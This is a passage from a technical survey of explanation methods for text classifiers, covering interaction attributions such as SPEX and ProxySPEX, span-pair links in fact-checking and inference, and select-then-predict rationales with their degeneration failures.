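The word scores and the interaction can also be computed from the coefficients in the table. Multiplying a single word's coefficient by −2 gives its Banzhaf value, a variant of the Shapley value that weights every mask of the other words equally. With only two words, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same, +0.85 for "never" and +0.65 for "fails". Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction of 3.7.

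Without the pair's coefficient, the explanation has only word scores, and its predictions are off by 0.925 on every mask. Both papers measure this kind of error with R², which they call faithfulness. R² compares an explanation's squared errors over all masks with the squared errors from always guessing the average score. A perfect reconstruction gets 1, guessing the average gets 0, and anything worse is negative. In this example, the word scores alone get 0.25, and adding one interaction raises R² to 1.

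The transform alone saves no work, since it turns 2^n scores into 2^n coefficients. It helps only if nearly all the coefficients are close to zero (sparsity) and the large ones belong to small groups of units. There is good evidence of sparsity in language models. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a model's output closely on every masked version of an input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that the vast majority of interactions were close to zero. But checking every mask is feasible only for inputs with few units, and even a small percentage can mean many interactions. With 12 units, 3% of all possible interactions is about 120.

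### Finding the groups with an error-correcting code

SPEX has to find the large coefficients without knowing which groups they belong to. Kang and colleagues draw eight random sets of words and combine them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the 256 scores in effect sorts all the original coefficients into 256 bins and gives the sum of each bin. Since nearly all of them are tiny, most bins should contain at most one large coefficient. SPEX does this three times with different random sets, so two large coefficients that share a bin once will probably not share one again.

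The number in a bin gives the size of its main coefficient but not which words that coefficient belongs to. To find out, SPEX runs the same 256 masks again with certain words switched between kept and masked. A coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of words in its group. Switching only "never" changes the sign for "never" and for the pair, and switching only "fails" does so for "fails" and for the pair. A coefficient that changes sign both times must belong to the pair.

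Switching one word at a time would take 100 repeats for a 100-word text, and the small coefficients in a bin could make some signs wrong. SPEX instead uses a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, to choose which sets of words to switch. The sequence of sign changes then works like a message sent over a noisy line, and a standard decoding algorithm can recover the group despite a few errors. With the paper's settings, basic decoding is certain to succeed if the number of wrong signs plus the number of words in the group is at most five. This takes 40 switches for texts of 93 to 215 words, and 55 for texts of 974 to 1,992 words.

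After SPEX decodes a group, it subtracts the group's coefficient from every bin that contains it. Some bins that held two large coefficients now hold one, so SPEX can decode them in the next round. The coefficients it finds make up a surrogate function, a formula that predicts the classifier's score for any mask.

For a text of 93 to 215 words, the procedure runs the classifier up to 31,488 times (3 × 256 × 41). Butler and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for 100 features. Both numbers are far smaller than the 79 million groups of up to five words in a 100-word text, but either is still a lot of computation to explain one prediction.

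### Better predictions for half-masked texts

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, nearly all from IMDB, and on 100 examples each from two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting or adding up information in a paragraph. The classifier for the reviews was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For the two question-answering datasets, they used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that writes its answers, and measured how likely it was to repeat its original answer when they masked parts of the input. They treated each word as an input unit in the reviews and DROP, and each sentence as a unit in HotpotQA.

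The table gives the average R² on 10,000 random test masks per example. Faith-Banzhaf is like Faith-Shap but gives all masks equal weight.

| Dataset and input length | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf, up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
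| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | too slow |

SPEX beat LIME at every length, although its lead was smaller on the longest inputs. For film reviews, pairs of words account for most of the improvement over word scores. Larger groups matter more for short HotpotQA inputs, where Faith-Banzhaf's R² rose from 0.63 with pairs to 0.77 with groups of three and 0.84 with groups of four. This makes sense because a question may need facts from three sentences.

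SHAP did far worse than LIME, with an R² of −17.31 on the longest reviews. Kang and colleagues do not find this surprising, because Shapley values are not designed to predict scores for masked texts. LIME is therefore the fairer comparison.

But R² mostly measures how well the surrogate predicts the classifier's outputs on texts with about half their words masked. For a 100-word review, about 96% of all masks keep between 40 and 60 words, and only one of the 2^100 masks leaves the review intact. This makes Hase and colleagues' objection to masking especially relevant. A surrogate can predict a classifier's outputs on fragments very well, but those outputs may have little to do with how it classifies whole reviews.

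HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and measured what share of the sentences in them were labelled. SPEX scored higher than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf with groups of up to three, regardless of the number of masks. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. These results are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but the model may have found its answer another way.

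### Four words in a trolley problem

One of the paper's case studies comes closer to showing that an interaction can be useful. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. They asked GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever. The correct answer is "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

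SHAP attributed the failure to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong interaction among four words, the two "trolleys" plus "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. A later account, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero.

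The interaction led to a specific edit that worked. However, this was a single prompt, and the account includes no test of replacing only "pulling" and "lever", or four other words, to see whether the whole group was needed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was wrong about as often on the same puzzle, but its strongest interactions involved different words, so the same edit might not have helped it.

### Decision trees that need a tenth of the runs

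ProxySPEX uses a pattern in SPEX's results that when an interaction is large, its subsets usually are too. Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. They score each of the k largest coefficients by removing one word at a time from its group and finding the fraction of the resulting groups that are also among the k largest. The rate is the average score. For example, suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty group, word 1, word 2, and the pair of words 1 and 3. The first three each score 1. The pair scores 1/2, because word 1 is in the list but word 3 is not. The rate is therefore 7/8.

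On 20 film reviews and 20 images with captions, the rate stayed above 80%. A stricter measure, which requires every subset to be in the list, was lower for longer lists but still high.

Some of this pattern comes from the Fourier transform itself. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to its score only if a text keeps three particular words. That rule produces eight coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the three words. We should therefore expect a high rate whenever a classifier responds to words that occur together. The pattern is still useful because it lets a method find a large group by starting with one of its words and adding others.

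Decision trees search in this way. ProxySPEX has three main steps:

1. Make random masks, each keeping about half of the words, and run the classifier on them.
2. Train gradient boosted trees to predict the classifier's score from the mask. These are a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.

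The third step is exact and needs no further runs of the classifier. Suppose a tree splits first on whether the mask keeps "never" and then on whether it keeps "fails". In the branch without "never", the score is 0 without "fails" and −1.2 with it, so the average is −0.6 and the coefficient for "fails" is (0 + 1.2) / 2 = 0.6. In the branch with "never", the score is −1.0 without "fails" and +1.5 with it, so the average is 0.25 and the coefficient for "fails" is (−1.0 − 1.5) / 2 = −1.25. Half the sum of the two "fails" coefficients is −0.325, the coefficient for "fails" in the whole tree. Half their difference is (0.6 + 1.25) / 2 = 0.925, the coefficient for the pair. The same operation works at every split of a larger tree, and the coefficients of several trees add up.

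Butler and colleagues ran their tests on reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the runs, or about 2,000 for 100 features. It was only about three times faster on reviews and five times faster on images, because training the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average than LASSO, a linear fit that sets many word scores to zero. With as few masks as ProxySPEX used, SPEX often did no better than LASSO.

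Another test used each method to choose a fixed number of words whose removal should change the output most. Removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than removing LASSO's. This result is more practical than R² because it measures the effect of removing a few words from a real text. The test also uses interactions without requiring anyone to read them.

Trees do poorly when a group of words interacts but its subsets lack the expected effects. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial function made of ten random five-word groups, in which no single word has an effect that would help a tree find the rest of its group. A real classifier might contain a few interactions like this, and ProxySPEX would probably miss them.

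ProxySPEX's coefficients also describe the trees rather than the classifier, so any error in the trees carries over into the explanation. To address this, Thies and colleagues developed ProxySHAP, which trains similar trees, then estimates the interactions in whatever the trees failed to predict and adds them as a correction. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by a wide margin. It also extracts interactions from deep trees much faster. However, the correction becomes noisy for large groups and long inputs, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. A film review of ordinary length has more features than that, so its explanation would still come mostly from the trees.

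### Two hundred coefficients and no readers

Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients are enough to match the faithfulness of the full set, which they present as a concise explanation. That is fewer numbers than one score per word in a 300-word review, but they are harder to read. A reader can glance at 300 coloured words in their original order, but there is no obvious way to show 200 overlapping groups on the page.

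A Fourier coefficient is also hard to interpret by itself, because it raises or lowers the score depending on whether a mask keeps an even or odd number of the words in its group. Möbius coefficients are better for display, because each one applies only if all the words in its group are present. "Never fails" becomes −1.0 for "never", −1.2 for "fails" and an extra +3.7 for both. The three-word rule that needed eight Fourier coefficients needs only one Möbius coefficient. However, the conversion can make a list longer, because the Fourier coefficient of a five-word group contributes to the Möbius coefficients of all 32 subsets of that group. SPEX searches in the Fourier form because that form is less sensitive to noise, and converts the result afterwards.

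Showing only the top five or ten interactions would solve the problem of length, but the published R² is for the whole surrogate. In Butler and colleagues' results, faithfulness rises steadily as the list gets longer, so a short list loses some of the accuracy that justified using interactions.

Neither paper tested its explanations on people. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading through interactions can be slow, and Butler and colleagues say that interactions are harder to parse than word scores. Both call for better visualizations.

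The most direct criticism comes from Bin Yu, a co-author of both the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers. Sanchez and Yu (2026), *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grades several explanation methods, including SPEX on HotpotQA, by five criteria. SPEX gets "partial" for its basic accuracy and relevance, for checks against expert knowledge, and for evidence that it works across many settings. It gets "unaddressed" for giving different people a shared, stable understanding and for leading to actions with confirmed benefits. Sanchez and Yu write that complex interactions between words or phrases are difficult to interpret even for researchers. They also point out that HotpotQA's human labels are a set of text with no information about how the parts combine, so matching them cannot validate an interaction. The "unaddressed" grade for actions seems slightly harsh given the trolley experiment,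 although that experiment is weak counterevidence because it edited only one prompt.

Work on displays for other kinds of data suggests that the difficulty is real. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that adds one feature at a time to a chart and shows how the prediction changes. Drawing a curve for every step quickly cluttered the chart, so the tool shows only the latest two steps and a baseline. Participants in *XALIGN* (2026), who included a meteorology data expert, could see which features mattered but found it harder to work out why the model had made a prediction, partly because of interactions. They suggested adding a plain-language summary.

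### The smallest set that guarantees the label

A reader who doesn't need 200 coefficients might prefer a simpler explanation, such as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine the label. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study a strict version of this, in which no change to the other features within an allowed range may alter the label as long as the selected features keep their values. DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency measure is much weaker because it checks only one alternative, the selected part on its own.

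A program called a verifier can prove that a set of features meets this condition, though even one proof can be very slow. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of small networks that each take one feature as input. For such a model, finding the smallest set that meets the condition takes a number of verifier calls proportional to the model's size. Refaeli and colleagues show that if each small network can take several features, even with a fixed limit on how many, finding the smallest set is as hard in the worst case as for an unrestricted neural network. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial number of verifier calls is then enough.

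The difficulty comes from features that the networks share, as their example shows. Two small networks both depend on feature 2, and the label is positive if their outputs add up to at least zero. When feature 2 is 0, the outputs are −2 and 3. When it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so feature 2 can vary without affecting the label. But a method that takes the worst case for each network separately gets −2 − 2 = −4 and wrongly concludes that feature 2 must stay fixed. If the networks share no features, their worst cases can be added up.

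Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first is to add up the separate worst cases anyway. The guarantee still holds, but the selected set may be larger than necessary. The second is exact and works if the interactions split the features into small groups with no links between them. They tested both on nine tabular datasets, against methods that start with all the features and remove one at a time. The exact method found smaller sets on all nine. On HELOC, a credit dataset, its sets contained 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for the two alternatives. The first method was faster on eight datasets but found the smallest sets on only four.

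None of the datasets contained text. A SPEX surrogate has a similar form, a sum of terms that each depend on a few words, so the same approach could in principle find the words that determine its label. But the guarantee would apply only to the surrogate, whose R² on long reviews was about 0.7. The exact method also needs a different kind of sparsity than SPEX does. If each word in a 100-word review interacts only with the next one, there are 99 interactions, which is very few by SPEX's standards. But these interactions link every word, so the exact method would have to treat all 100 words as a single group.

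## Links between passages when the input is a pair of texts

Some classifiers compare two texts. In fact-checking, the classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. In natural language inference, the task in MNLI, it decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails or contradicts another (the hypothesis). The label depends on how the two texts relate, which scores for individual words don't show. A link between a passage in one text and a passage in the other is a more useful unit of explanation.

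### Rodney King and the most populous county

Sun uses a claim that places the Rodney King riots in "the most populous county in the USA". It comes from *FEVER* (2018), a dataset of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. One evidence sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County, California. The other says that this county is the most populous in the country, so the evidence supports the claim. Sun imagines what three kinds of explanation might show:

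| Format | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Word highlights | "Rodney", "California", "USA" |
| Token pairs | "Rodney" – "Rodney"; "USA" – "California" |
| Span pairs | "Rodney King riots" – "Rodney King riots"; "the most populous county in the USA" – "Los Angeles County" |

The highlighted words would look the same if the classifier had only detected that both texts mention Rodney King. The pair "USA" and "California" shows a comparison, but not one about counties or population. The second span pair is a statement a reader can check.

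The claim follows only because both evidence sentences are about the same county. Even the span pairs miss this link, because it is between the two evidence sentences rather than between the claim and the evidence. Claims that require more than one evidence sentence are fairly common, making up 16.82% of claims according to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018).

### A score for every pair of words

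The claim has 14 words and its evidence has 51, which makes 714 pairs of words with one from each text. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduced Integrated Hessians, a method that can score all of them.

It builds on Integrated Gradients, which moves gradually from a blank baseline to the real input and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way. The resulting word score is itself a smooth function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients a second time, to the word score. This measures how much word j contributed to the importance of word i:

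score(i, j) = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫∫ αβ × ∂²f(b + αβ(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

Here f is the classifier's output, x is the input, b is the baseline, and α and β run from 0 to 1. The second derivative measures how the effect of one word changes as the other word changes. When a word is paired with itself, the score has an extra term for that word's own effect.

The invented scores for "never fails" can show what the method produces. Suppose the classifier's score is −1.0a − 1.2b + 3.7ab, where a and b rise from 0 to 1 as "never" and "fails" appear. This formula gives the same four scores as before, and Integrated Hessians turns it into this table:

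| | "never" | "fails" |
|---|---|---|
| "never" | −0.075 | 0.925 |
| "fails" | 0.925 | −0.275 |

Each row adds up to that word's Integrated Gradients score (0.85 and 0.65), and the whole table adds up to 1.5, the score of the phrase. But the two cells for the pair contain only half of the interaction of 3.7, and the diagonal cells contain the other half, so a small pair score doesn't necessarily mean a small interaction.

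Many networks use the ReLU activation function, whose graph consists of two straight lines. Its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the method would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, when they compute the explanation, which requires no retraining.

The method was tested on single texts. For "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network predicted negative and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". For a pair of texts, we would keep only the interactions between a word in one text and a word in the other.

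### Does the direction of a link matter?

Integrated Hessians gives a pair of words the same score in both directions. Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023) argue in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* that this hides which word depends on the other. Their method uses Shapley-style averages instead of gradients. The score from word j to word i is the contribution of i when j is present, minus its contribution when j is absent, averaged over orders in which j comes first. In "you might not buy the ideas", which BERT classified as negative, the score was 0.081 from "not" to "buy" and 0.039 from "buy" to "not".

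However, the published formula is symmetric for two words. In the "never fails" example, "never" contributes +2.7 with "fails" and −1.0 without it, a difference of 3.7. "Fails" contributes +2.5 with "never" and −1.2 without it, also a difference of 3.7. The symmetry holds when more words are added, because the weights depend only on how many other words are present. The differences that Lu and colleagues report must therefore come from sampling error (they used 500 samples per score) or from code that doesn't follow the formula.

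Their method beat five others at finding words whose deletion lowers the predicted label's probability, but the baselines look too weak. With BERT on SST and 20% of the words deleted, the baseline HEDGE scored 0.065 in their comparison, but over 0.44 in Chen and colleagues' test and in Ju and colleagues' repeat.

Bivariate Shapley, from *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (2023), produces different scores in the two directions. It averages a word's contribution over only the sets that contain the other word. "Never" given "fails" gets half of 2.7, or 1.35, and "fails" given "never" gets half of 2.5, or 1.25. Because nothing is subtracted, these scores mix a word's own effect with the interaction.

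### Joining pairs into passages

A list of the strongest pairs may be full of fragments like "USA" and "California". Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, turn word pairs into phrase pairs with community detection, a family of algorithms that find close-knit groups in a network. Here the network consists of tokens, and the pair scores are the strengths of the links between them. A community is a set of tokens with stronger links to each other than we would expect from the total strength of each token's incoming and outgoing links.

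The network includes only links between the two texts. Ray Choudhury and colleagues took the scores from the attention weights of BERT-style models, which control how much each token draws on the others. They used only the last-layer attention head (one of several parallel sets of weights) that contributed most to the prediction. Other scores for pairs of tokens would also work, which is useful because attention weights may not reliably show what influenced a prediction.

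The Louvain algorithm then finds the communities:

1. Put each token in a community of its own.
2. Move a token into a neighbour's community if this increases modularity, the amount by which the links inside communities exceed what chance would produce.
3. Stop when no move increases modularity.

As an invented example, suppose the claim and the evidence each contain the tokens "riots" and "County". Each token has a link of 8 to the same word in the other text and a link of 1 to the different word, so its links total 9. If we rewired the network at random but kept those totals, the expected link between any two tokens would be 9 × 9 / 36 = 2.25. The links of 8 are well above this and the links of 1 are below it, so the algorithm puts the two "riots" tokens in one community and the two "County" tokens in another.

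Within each community, neighbouring tokens from the same text form spans, and each span from one text is paired with each span from the other. A pair's score is the sum of the links between its two spans.

Some of the results are easy to understand. When a photo caption about "One tan girl" contradicted a sentence about "a boy", the top link joined those two phrases. But the algorithm doesn't require a span to be a meaningful phrase, and other top links joined "feeling" with "is" and "while" with "watches".

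### Three formats in twelve comparisons

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) directly compared word highlights, token pairs and span pairs in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They used 4,000 examples from each training, development and test set of FEVER and SNLI, a natural language inference dataset whose premises are photo captions. The classifiers were BERT-base and BART-base, which has both an encoder and a decoder.

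Three techniques produced each format. Word scores came from SHAP, attention weights and Integrated Gradients. Token pairs came from bivariate Shapley, attention weights and a method that applies the idea of Integrated Gradients to attention links. The Louvain algorithm then turned each set of token pairs into span pairs. Testing the three techniques with two models on two datasets gave twelve comparisons.

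A single span pair can contain ten words, so removing the top span pair will usually change the prediction more than removing the top word. Sun and colleagues corrected for this by removing or keeping the same number of distinct words for every explanation format. Their versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure how often the label changes or stays the same, respectively, rather than how far its probability falls.

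The table shows how many of the twelve comparisons each format won. The first two rows follow Sun and colleagues' own counts, and the others come from their published scores.

| Property | Words | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agreement with annotators, by word | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulatability | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Low complexity (one tie) | 4 | 1 | 6 |

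Span pairs won most often on every measure except comprehensiveness, where they never won. These wins are not equally meaningful, because on FEVER both span pairs and token pairs struggled to beat randomly chosen text on sufficiency.

The simulatability test used a second model instead of people. Sun and colleagues trained it to predict the first model's labels, with or without explanations marked in the text. Marking span pairs raised its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances two kinds of error) by between 1.8 and 7.9 points. The largest gain was for BART on SNLI with Shapley scores, but word highlights raised F1 by 8.3 points in the same comparison. When the explanations came after the text instead of being marked within it, span pairs scored highest in only two of the six comparisons for BERT, though they did so in all six for BART.

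Complexity is the entropy of the importance scores, which is low when a few items have most of the total. It is a poor measure of reading effort, since the pair "while" and "watches" would count as a simple explanation if its score were far above the rest.

None of the masking tests checks the links themselves. Sun and colleagues split each pair into words and removed those words, so a pair could score well because each passage matters on its own. To test the link, they would have had to mask each passage alone, then both together, and calculate the four-term difference.

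### Why whole phrases cost comprehensiveness

Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations. Much of it probably comes from the small words inside phrases. "The most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County" take up ten of the limited number of words an explanation can select, including "the" twice and "in" once. A word-based method can instead select the ten words that influence the classifier most, so removing them changes the label more often. But people mark phrases, so a method that selects whole phrases will match more of the words they marked.

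Ray Choudhury and colleagues' results support this explanation. They asked people to mark both long and short spans, then measured how much the predicted label's probability fell per word removed. For contradictions in SNLI, it fell by 0.215 per word for short spans with opposite meanings, such as "women" and "men", but by only 0.088 for the longer phrases.

Repetition can similarly mean that a link is sufficient for the label but not necessary. The evidence about the riots mentions Los Angeles County twice, so a classifier might still find the match after one mention is removed.

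Classifiers may also rely on things that people would not mark. If a classifier has learned to guess the label from the claim alone, a faithful explanation would highlight words in the claim and nothing in the evidence. Span pairs cannot express this because each pair must include a passage from both texts. Ray Choudhury and colleagues' data contain a possible sign of such one-sided reliance. For entailment in SNLI, removing one human-marked span and a random span from the other text lowered the probability more than removing a human-marked pair.

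Some of the conflict may be specific to the Louvain algorithm, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. A method that chose phrases by the effect of removing them might do better on comprehensiveness.

### What agreement with annotators proves

The human links come from SpanEx, a dataset that Ray Choudhury and colleagues built from 7,071 SNLI and FEVER examples. For each example, three annotators marked matching spans and labelled the relation between them, for instance as synonyms or antonyms.

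The annotators saw the correct label before they started, but not any classifier's prediction, so their links explain why that label is right. If a classifier wrongly decides that evidence refutes a claim, an explanation that closely matches the human links probably hides the mistake. Agreement with the human links therefore tests plausibility, and high agreement alone cannot show that the classifier used those passages.

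Comparing explanations with human annotations isn't a precise test of plausibility, because people can reasonably mark the same example in different ways. Only one of the three annotators marked the exact span pair in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the dataset and span length. When all three marked the same pair, they mostly agreed on the relation.

Randomly chosen span pairs can match the annotators' words about as well as pairs chosen by real methods. For BERT on SNLI, random pairs scored 77.0 out of 100, and the three real methods scored between 75.6 and 78.3. The sentences are short and the annotators marked much of them, so almost any selection will overlap with the marked words. Across all twelve comparisons, span pairs beat their random baseline seven times, while word highlights beat theirs only twice.

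The evidence for span pairs is better on a stricter score, which requires the explanation to link the right passages to each other. Span pairs beat token pairs in all twelve comparisons and random span pairs in eleven. The best result was 57.4, for BERT's attention weights on SNLI, where random pairs scored 33.8. No method scored above 29 on FEVER.

SpanEx also leaves out FEVER claims that need several evidence sentences, so it would have excluded the claim about the Rodney King riots. The results therefore don't cover the kind of claim for which a reader might most need to see the links. None of these experiments had people use span pairs to check a verdict, although a later system, CLUE, turns the pairs into written explanations for that purpose.

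## Extracted rationales: from beer reviews to the ERASER benchmark

Word scores, phrase trees and span pairs are reconstructions of what a classifier did with a whole text, and they may be wrong. An extracted rationale avoids this problem by changing the classifier. One network selects a few words from the text, and another predicts the label from those words alone. The selected words are the explanation.

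Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design for neural text models in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They called the two networks the generator and the encoder, but other papers call them the selector and the predictor.

### A price for every word and every gap

The selector gives each word a probability, and a random draw with that probability keeps or drops the word. Lei and colleagues train both networks together to minimize the average of this cost:

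cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between keeping and dropping)

The squared error is low only if the kept words are enough to predict the rating. λ₁ is the penalty for each kept word, and λ₂ is the penalty for each switch between kept and dropped words, which favours unbroken phrases. In the main experiment, λ₂ was twice λ₁. A run of three words in the middle of a review then adds 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 7λ₁ to the loss, while three scattered words add 3λ₁ + 6λ₂ = 15λ₁. The training data contain ratings but no marked rationales, so the selector has to learn which words are useful from the ratings alone.

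Training is hard because a word is either in or out. Networks normally learn from gradients, which show how a slight change in a weight would change the error. But a word cannot be slightly selected, so no ordinary gradient passes from the predictor's error back to the selector. Nor can a program try every selection, since a 145-word review has more than 10^43 of them. Lei and colleagues instead draw a few selections at random and make the cheaper ones more likely, a technique called REINFORCE:

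gradient for the selector = average over the draws of [cost × gradient of log P(selection)]

With so few draws, this estimate is noisy. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) replaces the yes-or-no draw with a random number between 0 and 1 that often lands on exactly 0 or 1, so gradients can pass through it.

The main test used reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where people rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a model could predict the appearance rating from praise of the taste. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings were less closely related. They tested the rationales on 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence by aspect. They measured precision, the percentage of selected words that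 came from a sentence about the right aspect.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Linear classifier | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |

The rationales for appearance contained about 14% of the words, and those for the other two aspects contained 7%. For one beer rated five stars for appearance, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". But the test only checks the topic of the selected words, so "color" alone would count as correct even though it doesn't indicate the rating.

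### Only the rationale reaches the predictor

A low word score is only an estimate that the word had little effect, whereas in the select-then-predict design, words outside the rationale cannot affect the predictor. Hase and colleagues' objection to masking also applies much less here, because the predictor learns from fragments throughout training.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe how people might act on such an explanation, which offers clearer next steps than most displays of word scores. Someone disputing a decision could point to a passage that the selector wrongly left out, or argue that the selected passage supports a different label. A developer could see whether an error came from selecting the wrong text or from misclassifying the right text, which need different fixes.

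The main drawback is that the design requires a new classifier, so it cannot explain one already in use. The new classifier is also often less accurate, because it uses only a fraction of the text.

### A full stop for praise, a comma for complaints

Unfortunately, a selector can pass on the label without passing on any reasons for it. Here are two invented reviews:

| Review | True label | Rationale | Prediction |
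|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark brown, with a thick creamy head. Lovely." | positive | "." | positive |
| "Cloudy, with no head. Looks like dishwater." | negative | "," | negative |

Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and that every review contains both a full stop and a comma. The presence of a full stop then doesn't help predict a review's label. But if the selector picks the full stop only from positive reviews and the comma only from negative ones, the predictor can always get the label right, because the selector has already classified the review and encoded the result in its choice of punctuation.

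This code even has a lower cost function value than an honest rationale. Both give perfect predictions, but the penalty is at most λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 5λ₁ for a single punctuation mark and 7λ₁ for "thick creamy head". The code also scores perfectly on sufficiency, since the predictor needs nothing else.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this failure degeneration. When they trained Lei and colleagues' design on sentences about beers' appearance and required very short rationales, it tended to select colour words. From one positive review it took "dark-brown/black color" and left out the "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a positive review and others to signal a negative one. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read everything. This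 gap is consistent with a colour code that worked better on the training reviews than on new ones, but a weak, real link between colour and rating could produce a similar result. Either way, all those colour words would have counted as correct in the original precision test.

Yu and colleagues' remedy adds a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. Training rewards the selector for making this network fail. They also tried a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then selects words to go with that label. They limited all rationales to about eight words.

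| Design | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| with the third network | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector that predicts the label first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| with the third network | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The selector that predicts first almost matched the 87.1% accuracy of a classifier with the full text. But the words it left out were nearly as informative as the whole review, so its rationales had captured very little of the evidence. The third network reduced this problem, but accuracy from the left-out words was still 73.6%, far above the 51% possible with no words at all. People also found less evidence in the words that the best design left out. Two evaluators who read only those words said they could not tell the sentiment of 54.0% of reviews, compared with 43.5% for the original design.

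### The decision inside the selection

Jacovi and Goldberg call rationales "Trojan explanations" when they carry information in a way the reader would not expect. To look for such rationales, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For Lei and colleagues' design, this classifier was right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% of the time on news articles with four possible topics. Counts of punctuation marks and capital letters in the rationale, together with its length, predicted 57.8% of the decisions on film reviews, compared with 51.2% for the same counts from the full text.

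Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results do not prove that the predictor uses such signals. If unhappy reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end, a selector that chooses words only for their meaning will also choose later words in negative reviews.

A rationale can mislead even when the selector uses no code. In another of their examples, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed that it's so short". Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It chooses the negative label because of that word but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, having learned that annotators mark such words as rationales. The predictor receives "disappointed" and predicts negative. The explanation is accurate about the predictor, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the outcome. A reader would conclude that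 the classifier had misunderstood a mild complaint and would not learn about its prejudice against Iran.

This is more serious than the punctuation code, because a rationale of full stops at least looks suspicious. Comparing rationales with human ones won't help either, since a person would also mark "disappointed".

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The classifier first predicts the label from the full text, a selector then picks out evidence, and a final check confirms that the classifier gives the same label for the evidence alone. The selector cannot influence the prediction because it runs afterward, and accuracy does not fall. But a rationale chosen this way is only enough to support the label, and other words may also have affected the prediction.

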